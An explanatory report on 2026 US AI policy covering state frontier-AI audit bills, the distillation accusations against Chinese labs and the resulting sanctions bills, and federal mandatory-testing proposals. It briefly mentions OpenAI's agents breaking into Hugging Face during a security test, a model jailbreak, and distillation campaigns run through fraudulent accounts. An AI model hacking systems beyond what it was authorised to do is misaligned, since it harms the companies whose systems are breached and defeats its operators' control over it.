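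Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, argued that SB 315 mostly required what leading companies already did voluntarily, but would set a baseline for all of them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was pushing for similar laws in other states. Lehane (2026) called this strategy "reverse federalism" in a July essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would adopt matching laws, and Congress could later turn them into a national standard. The Illinois sponsors also preferred federal rules. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, said he would not have sponsored it if the federal government had acted.

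Opponents attacked the audits on two grounds. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, said that small companies would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. That objection was mistaken, because the bill applied to developers with revenue above $500 million. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, which counts Google among its members, complained that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". His objection was stronger, because few firms had audited a frontier developer before, though the 2028 start date left some time to prepare. His group's opposition does not prove that Google opposed the bill.

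### The two Massachusetts texts

Massachusetts legislators included rules for frontier AI developers in a long economic development bill. The text changed several times in a month, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions.

A joint committee approved the first version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5527* (2026), on 22 June. It required a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer was complying with the law. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association, opposed the audit in a letter of 1 July. They argued that no recognised standards, licences or oversight yet existed for AI auditors, and that Massachusetts should first study the problem, as Virginia had decided to do (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They made the same case in a second letter against a House amendment with a similar audit (CCIA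 and SIIA, 2026).

On 16 July the Senate's budget committee produced a version of the bill without audits, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026). OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill five days later, probably meaning this version. On 23 July the Senate added an amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which brought back the yearly audit and added independent evaluation of the models, and passed the bill the same day. Ryan reported that Anthropic has since called the proposal the country's "clearest and strongest" AI legislation.

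The table compares the text that OpenAI probably endorsed with the one that Anthropic supports.

| Clause | Text of 16 July | Text as amended on 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered in full | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the time of release, with a summary of risk assessments | The same |
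| Company's overall risk report | None; summaries of risks from internal use go to the attorney general, usually every three months | Adds a public report on released models and any much stronger internal ones, updated at least every 180 days |
| Outside compliance audit | None | Every year |
| Outside evaluation of models | None required, but the plan must explain how the company uses outsiders | At least every 120 days, for each type of catastrophic risk |
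| Independence of outsiders | No rule | No financial dependence on the developer, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, through a suit by the attorney general | The same |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None |

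Reports gave different intervals for the audits because the amendment sets three. Outsiders must evaluate the models at least every 120 days, or about four months. The company must update its own risk report every 180 days and hire a compliance auditor once a year. In its press release *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate correctly described the outside evaluations as taking place every four months.

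Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that Anthropic had endorsed a version requiring independent tests every six months, weeks before OpenAI's endorsement. An earlier draft may have required them, since Anthropic first endorsed the bill before the Senate adopted the amendment. Axios also reported that the version OpenAI endorsed did not let the attorney general sue for civil penalties. The 16 July text has a penalty clause, so either the article was wrong on this point or OpenAI endorsed a version other than the committee's.

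The amended bill would give an evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and would let the evaluator question the company. The evaluator would assess each catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by harm to at least 50 people or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The evaluator would also assess how well the models can automate AI research, review the company's risk report and state any disagreement with it. The public would see a redacted version of these findings.

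The amendment's penalty clause lists missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own plan, but not failure to hire an evaluator. If a company didn't hire one, the attorney general would probably have to sue over the missing report instead.

Two of the bill's definitions matter for open-weight models. A developer doesn't have to count a risk that comes from information available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. It could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already provides the same dangerous information. The bill also defines the "inadvertent release" of weights as a safety incident, so a deliberate open release would not count as one.

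### What audits at different intervals would miss

Suppose a company releases a new version of its model on the first day of January, April, July and October. An evaluator first visits on 15 January and tests only the newest version on each visit. How many versions the evaluator never tests depends on the interval between visits.

| Interval | Visits a year | New versions between visits | Versions replaced before a visit, per year |
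|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Six months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twelve months | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If the evaluator visits every four months, in January, May and September, it misses only the October version. With only one visit a year, it also misses the April and July versions. Even on the four-month schedule, the July version is on sale for eleven weeks before the evaluator tests it. A warning in September would come too late for an open-weight model, and the Massachusetts bill does not require an outside evaluation before release.

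A yearly audit of the developer can find failures in versions that no evaluator tested. For example, a company's plan might require a biological weapons test before each release, but staff might skip it in July to meet a deadline. An evaluator who tests the September model may find nothing wrong, while an auditor who reads the year's records can find the missing test. The auditor can also look for an unreported incident, poor protection of the weights or managers who lack the authority to delay a release. But if the company ran every test it had promised and the tests were too easy, the audit may miss a danger that an evaluator with better tests could discover. The amendment requires both checks because they can find different problems.

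### The objections to Massachusetts

OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August asking Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI had endorsed the 16 July text, the request was a small step towards stricter rules, because Illinois requires yearly audits and that text required none. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

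Differences between state laws add compliance costs, but the laws rarely contradict each other. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in New York and Illinois and the longer ones in California and Massachusetts. One compliance audit, with some additions, could probably satisfy both Illinois and Massachusetts. The 120-day evaluation would be an extra duty, and OpenAI's real disagreement is about whether it is worth the cost.

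OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that defenders need. The amended bill gives little support for this, since evaluations would be scheduled by the calendar, releases would not have to wait for them, and the state could not use the findings to stop a company's work. A company might still delay a model to avoid a bad public report, or because the staff who deal with evaluators are also needed for the launch.

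Google also opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* in early September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* repeated the report and added that safety groups sided with Anthropic. Press coverage is weaker evidence than a signed letter from Google, but the reported opposition fits the company's stated preference for audits of process.

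The trade groups' complaint about missing standards is harder to answer. The amendment requires the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and help new evaluators with funding. But this plan is due up to a year after the act takes effect, while the first audits and evaluations could fall due from January 2027. For a time, companies would choose and pay evaluators before the state had published standards for them. The groups' concern about small businesses and start-ups was less convincing, since the audit applied only to large frontier developers.

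The House and Governor Maura Healey, who had not included AI safeguards in her original bill, both had to agree before the Senate's text could become law. In September the bill was with a conference committee, a small group from both chambers that negotiates a final version. The legislature's new rules allowed a vote on such a bill after the traditional 31 July deadline, according to *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026). In early October, Senator Barry Finegold, who led the work on the bill, was still arguing for state safeguards at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The evaluation duty does not appear to have become law by 4 December 2026, so the 120-day rule is best treated as a Senate proposal.

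### OpenAI's California endorsements

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of the state frontier laws called reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Six days later OpenAI announced its support for four California bills and called for mandatory national rules. The bills covered independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and the protection of children who use chatbots (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Newsom had signed two of them the day before, so OpenAI's statement could no longer affect his decision on those two. OpenAI had already said that it "strongly supports"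 the bill on children and chatbots, SB 1119, in a signed letter to Newsom dated 28 August (OpenAI, 2026).

Two of the four bills bear directly on the dispute in Massachusetts:

- **SB 813**, by Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with independent organisations that assess AI systems. In its first version, from 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. That version had something in common with Illinois's SB 3444, although an outside body would have had to examine the developer first.
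- **AB 1405**, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with the auditors. As first drafted, it would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on their conduct and reports.

Such laws could help answer the complaint that nobody has defined a qualified AI auditor. They do not by themselves require a developer to be evaluated every four months, so OpenAI could support them and still oppose the Massachusetts amendment.

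Stanciuc wrote that OpenAI was now trying to toughen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. The August 2025 letter to Newsom supports a milder description, since OpenAI had asked for an alternative way to comply rather than for the bill's defeat. Lehane (2026) explained the new approach in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that AI capabilities had entered a new chapter and that policy had to do the same. He wanted a "bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

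This explains why OpenAI might accept bills it considers flawed, but not which of its earlier objections it had dropped. More capable models and the Hugging Face attack are both plausible reasons for the change. The attack made it harder for OpenAI to argue against outside checks. The company also had a commercial reason to favour matching state laws, because it could meet them with one set of procedures. In the same announcement, OpenAI asked Congress to require alignment evaluations before a model's release, which is stricter than anything in the Massachusetts bill it had opposed three weeks earlier.

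## Distillation: from company accusations to bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about outside evaluations in Massachusetts, but both complained to Washington about distillation, accusing Chinese companies of training models on American models' answers without permission. Republicans and Democrats in Congress largely accepted the complaint and wrote bills against the practice in 2026, relying partly on the companies' own figures.

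### Why distillation is cheap

A developer builds a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens. The developer then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, which takes good examples. The developer can pay experts to write them, or let the model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Both are expensive. A customer can get the result of that work for the price of a query, because a strong model's answer to a hard problem already contains it.

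The training itself is simple. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the developer adjusts the student model to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A company that distils its own model can also use the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, which carries more information. An outsider usually sees only the finished text.

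DeepSeek published a good example of distillation with its R1 model in January 2025. Its researchers used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, did better than a model of the same size that the researchers had trained through large-scale trial and error. Because DeepSeek owned R1, this was ordinary, permitted distillation.

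Distillation cannot replace the first stage. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A company therefore needs a fairly strong model before the answers are much use to it. Hansen (2026) makes this point in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, citing reporting in The New York Times. Distillation gives the student's developer a model that behaves more like the teacher, but not the teacher's weights, architecture or training data.

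It's less clear how far the copied behaviour extends beyond the subjects of the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation brought a model closer to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, a lab can't prevent this by having its model refuse dangerous questions. But the report gives no experimental details, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was.

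### Why existing law fits poorly

The American labs' terms of use forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models. A lab can close a violator's account and sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that buys recorded conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Even a lab that won in an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

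Copyright is a worse fit. American law protects only works with a human author, so a lab can hardly claim copyright in text that its model wrote. Copyright also does not cover abilities, such as skill at finding bugs in code.

Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but labs sell their models' answers to the public. The federal statute also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a lawfully obtained product functions. A lab would have a better case if someone lied about their identity to get access, or extracted reasoning the lab had deliberately hidden. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, suits cases of stolen credentials better than cases where a customer logs in normally and then breaks the terms of use.

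In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) thought anti-hacking and trade secret laws were probably not enough against coordinated extraction linked to a foreign state. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. So the labs had some legal claims, but no law written for the conduct they were describing.

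### The accusations

OpenAI was the first to complain. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, it told reporters that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish the evidence. Early in 2026, it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's answers to build an imitation without safeguards and had adapted when OpenAI tried to stop it, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

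In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and the model's reply.

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic also told White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September it published counts for five companies and named two more without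 a count.

| Company | February post | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not reported | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not reported | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not reported | Named, no count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Not reported | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
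| Xiaomi | Not named | Not reported | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | Not reported | Named, no count |
| Total | More than 16 million | 28.8 million | About 190 million, by addition |

All the company counts are minimums. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together.

The June letter covers all of May, so if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges came before 6 June. The other 120 million or more would then have come in the following eight weeks, at over two million a day. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If the campaign grew, closing accounts and publicly accusing the company had done little to stop it.

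### How much the figures prove

Every number in the table comes from Anthropic, and neither of its reports mentions an independent check. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, which for the February campaigns relied on its own technical records and, in some cases, on industry partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms. Those partners may well be right, but any that are rival American labs share Anthropic's commercial interest in the accusation.

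On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, stating that the government had its own information about foreign distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. That makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts. Anthropic's two reports include no response from the companies they accuse, and those companies have the best evidence of what they trained on.

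Anthropic's exchange counts are better evidence of how heavily the accused companies used Claude against its terms than of how much their models learned from it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it's unclear what happened to the rest. Most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu went into cleaning up data Zhipu had already collected.

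This matters for a larger claim Anthropic made in the February post, that the fast progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic added that distillation at scale itself needs advanced chips, which is reasonable because training on the answers takes computation. But to show how much the labs' progress depends on its models, Anthropic would have to compare a Chinese model with the same model trained without Claude's answers, and it has no access to such a pair.

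### From company reports to senators' speeches

Senators soon used these numbers to promote an antitrust bill. Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), states as fact that Anthropic "caught" Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It doesn't mention that Anthropic was the only source for the count.

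On 3 December 2026 Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, reportedly cited 160 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's February post gave the same number of accounts but only 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has not published a figure of 160 million. Its nearest is the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba in September, which were unrelated to the 24,000 accounts. If the report of Kim's words is accurate, he either overstated the February count tenfold or combined the accounts from one disclosure with a rounded total from another. His figures would mean about 6,700 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the February post.

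### Two bills to punish distillers

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first bill, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. On 5 August the Republican senators Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and the Democrats Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto announced a tougher Senate version, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026).

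Scott received Anthropic's letter eight weeks before he co-sponsored the BLADE Act. The letter may have helped win his support, but it can't be the source of the Act's central definition, which closely follows the one Huizenga had introduced in April.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would work like this:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would assess which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, or had supplied the false accounts. By June Huizenga had moved this job to the Commerce Department.
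2. The government would publish a list of the attackers.
3. An interagency committee would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to a company on it.
4. The president could freeze the offenders' property in the United States under emergency economic powers.

The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) would make both penalties mandatory. Commerce would have to add each attacker to the Entity List, and the president would have to freeze its property unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

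The bills also treat past conduct differently. Under Huizenga's text, the blacklist vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, although the president could still freeze property over earlier ones. The BLADE Act would require listing companies for earlier attacks too. Being put on the Entity List could hurt Alibaba in particular. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced American chips to the company, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

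The table also includes the antitrust bill by Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California). The bill deals with cooperation among American labs and would not penalize distillation.

| | Huizenga bill, as introduced | BLADE Act | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model, by getting round access limits, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such use | Nearly identical | Covers the risk that China or another listed country distils or steals AI in a way that seriously threatens national security, along with several other dangers |
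| Evidence | A government assessment, which can infer the purpose from volume, timing, coordinated accounts and similar patterns | The same | A company sued under antitrust law must prove that it acted in good faith and only for security |
| Penalty | Public list, a vote on the Entity List, optional sanctions | Public list, compulsory Entity List and sanctions, with a presidential waiver | None for distillers |
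| Protection for lawful distillation | Excludes training that the owner's terms or permission allow | The same | None, and less need for it |

Representative Pat Harrigan's bill, reported in October, calls for federal guidance. Guidance is also a small part of the two sanctions bills, which would have the government publish best practices for detecting and preventing extraction.

### What the definition covers

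The three branches of the definition are alternatives, so breaking the terms of use is enough even if the customer gave a real name and paid. In its September report, Anthropic defined illicit distillation more narrowly, reserving the term for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. Neither bill sets a minimum scale, although the BLADE Act has "large-scale" in its full title.

Both bills would cover a university group in Toronto that trained a small model on 500 of Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms. Canada isn't a country of concern, but the bills also apply to any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they are. If Commerce identified the group, the BLADE Act would require the government to blacklist it and freeze its American property. Officials would be very unlikely to pursue such a case, but the text leaves that to their judgment. Because both bills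 apply only to foreigners, neither would cover a group in Boston that did the same thing.

Maldonado objected to making federal sanctions depend on private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She wanted Congress to require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. That standard would spare the Toronto group if it had used its own name, but still cover what Anthropic alleges Alibaba did.

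The exclusion for lawful distillation gives researchers little protection, because the model's owner decides what its terms allow and could narrow the exclusion by rewriting them. Maldonado proposed explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

She also criticised the evidence behind the public list, because the government would probably depend on disclosures from the AI companies and a wrongly listed organisation might never learn why. She proposed publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing, with classified sources left out. The two bills require an unclassified report to Congress, but they bar the government from publishing a lab's confidential information in the list without the lab's permission. A lab could therefore help to put a foreign competitor on the list while keeping its own evidence private.

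Both bills open with a statement of purpose that lists weights and architectures among the things extraction attacks acquire, though distillation obtains neither. A legislator who read only the opening could mistake distillation for the theft of a file. The statement has no legal force, however, and the operative definition refers more accurately to a model's capabilities.

### Sharing information among the labs

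By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation, The Straits Times reported. This helps because each lab sees only its own traffic, and a company that loses its accounts at one lab can try another. Six large companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members, according to Just Security.

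American antitrust law makes companies careful about agreements with competitors. They can ask the authorities in advance whether a plan is lawful, but Just Security pointed out that an answer often takes months. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give them a defence in court for two kinds of cooperation:

- They could exchange information and assistance about listed security risks, including distillation by a hostile country. They could not use this as cover for fixing prices, dividing up markets or organising a boycott.
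- They could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of what they planned to restrict.

The second of these goes well beyond distillation. A joint delay could be a sensible response to a dangerous model, but it could also suit companies that would rather not race each other. For this reason, the drafters put the burden of proof on the companies. They also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction against a plan likely to increase overall security risks.

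The sponsors list Google among the bill's supporters. OpenAI seemed less interested. According to NDTV Profit, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He was talking about safety in general rather than distillation, but his remark makes it harder to argue that antitrust law prevents the largest labs from cooperating at all. Smaller companies with fewer lawyers may have more reason to worry about antitrust law.

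Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told the press the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the AI companies were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers.

### What reached the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. In June Huizenga offered his whole bill as an amendment to a larger House measure (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Representative Bob Latta proposed adding an antitrust exemption to the same measure. Any House member can file an amendment, so neither filing shows that the House accepted the text.

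In September NDTV Profit, citing one unnamed person, reported that the Banks-Schiff bill had become part of an annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, by 1 December lawmakers were circulating possible wording for the final 2027 bill that included provisions from the BLADE Act, as part of a bipartisan push for tighter chip export controls that had gained momentum in November.

On this evidence, the antitrust exemption had probably reached a draft of the defence bill, and the distillation sanctions were still under negotiation at the start of December. Neither was law. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new members take their seats in January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. The BLADE Act could return fairly easily because it has Democratic sponsors in the Senate, which Democrats will control.

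### Objections and the labs' replies

The labs don't dispute that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to distilling someone else's model through fraud. The July open-weights letter also distinguishes the technique from unlawful extraction, so the two sides are closer on the principle than their public argument suggests. They differ over whether breaking a lab's terms without fraud should count as unlawful, and the two sanctions bills adopt the labs' position on that question.

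A second objection is that the labs trained their own models on other people's work without asking. It arose as soon as Anthropic made its February accusation, and Fortune (2026) covered the dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The objection has substance. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that training on copyrighted works is fair use, which requires no permission.

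The judge in the authors' case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic can draw a similar line for distillation, since it complains about false accounts and stolen credentials rather than about learning from text. That is a fair answer on fraud, but it works less well for a customer who used a real name, paid for the answers and then trained on them. Anyone who thinks an AI company may learn from any book it buys needs a further reason why another company may not learn from answers it buys. The labs can point to the loss of safeguards and to the contract their customers accept, which bookshops do not require.

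The third objection concerns models built without distillation. A foreign developer that never queried an American model falls outside both definitions. But many programmers, including those who build AI models, use Claude or ChatGPT to write code. The bills let officials infer an extraction attack from the volume of queries and from how closely the queries follow another model's development. Heavy use of a coding assistant in the months before a release could look like such an attack. The developer would then have to persuade the government that it had used the answers for something else, and the bills do not provide a hearing for this.

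Other critics doubt that sanctions would work. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect the government's plan to frighten China's labs. Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies in China, and a blacklist would not by itself stop them from opening accounts under other names. Supporters reply that the penalties raise the cost of distillation. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued that Huizenga's bill closes a loophole in the chip controls that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. Sanctions would probably be more effective against large companies that trade abroad, such as Alibaba, than against a small laboratory with no American suppliers or property.

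They would also do little about models that are already public. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American labs see the Chinese open-weight models as essentially stolen goods, while businesses around the world use them to save money. If the president froze the property of a company like Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, Americans could no longer pay for its services. It is less certain whether they could still download its weights for free, because the emergency powers law generally exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and neither bill settles whether a model's weights would qualify. That may be the most important question the bills leave open for American companies that have built products on these models.

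## Federal proposals for mandatory testing, June and July 2026

The distillation bills would punish foreign companies for copying American models, but they would not require models to be tested. Mandatory testing returned to the federal agenda in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April how good AI had become at finding weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a preview version found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

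Before Mythos, supporters of mandatory tests had mostly argued from predictions. Governor Newsom had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and Anthropic had told the White House in 2025 that developers should have to test if there was evidence of critical risks. Mythos provided some evidence by finding unknown flaws in computer systems. Owners can use a list of such flaws to repair their systems, but attackers can use it to break in, so the government had a practical reason to care about when a model was released and who got it first.

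The count of vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic, and no American law had required the company to look for them. Mythos is therefore better evidence that testing is useful than that it should be mandatory. The argument for a mandate is that the next developer to build such a model may be less careful.

Between 2 June and 22 July, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and two House members published five texts on mandatory testing. They agree that the most capable models need outside scrutiny but disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

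### The executive order and the June export controls

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed it in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

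The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a review that would work like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
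3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under the order, its section on frontier models also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of a model's "development, publication, release, or distribution". Publication and distribution would include putting weights online. But the review suits a staged release, in which a few partners get the model first, whereas many open-weight developers publish to everyone at once. The review also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model dangerous only in biology.

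Later in June, after the Fable 5 jailbreak, the government issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is probably why the ban on foreign nationals also applied to Anthropic's staff.

The order neither authorised nor prevented this directive. Its ban on licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export control.

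This is the basis of the argument that voluntary review had become licensing in practice. A developer that knows officials can shut down its model will find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 that summer fits the argument. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had already titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

The comparison with licensing is slightly overstated, because the directive responded to a particular weakness and did not require Anthropic to get approval for its next model. But informal pressure is in one respect worse for a developer than a licence, because a licensing law would normally include a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Informal pressure also works badly for open-weight models, because officials would have to apply it before publication, when they know least about how people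 will misuse the model.

### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the same day as the executive order. In March 2025 the company had wanted federal testing to be "purely voluntary", but it now wanted Congress to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment.

CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI said CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments", but left open the possibility of the office taking on new responsibilities later.

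Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also proposed duties taken from the state laws, including public safety plans, incident reports and a yearly compliance audit. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review developers, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, weeks after it backed the liability shield in Illinois.

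The blueprint does not mention open-weight models, but it would affect them by requiring federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In 2025 OpenAI had suggested keeping some Chinese models out of allied data centres. The blueprint's proposal does not name China, but it would keep many Chinese open-weight models off government machines. It would apply equally to untested American models.

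The think-tank analyst Fatima Faisal Khan reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title (Khan, 2026). She described the evaluation as more like advice than a condition of release, and argued that publicity and the threat of lawsuits may discourage a reckless release but cannot undo a catastrophe. She was most critical of the deadline, because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes.

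OpenAI said it withheld a veto because evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepted that keeping a government censor out of release decisions has real value. There is also a practical argument for the deadline, because without it an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model for months. A fixed-length extension would address much of that worry.

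### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. A year earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed a federal transparency standard instead of a ban on state laws. In the framework, the company said transparency was no longer enough and the government should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous models.

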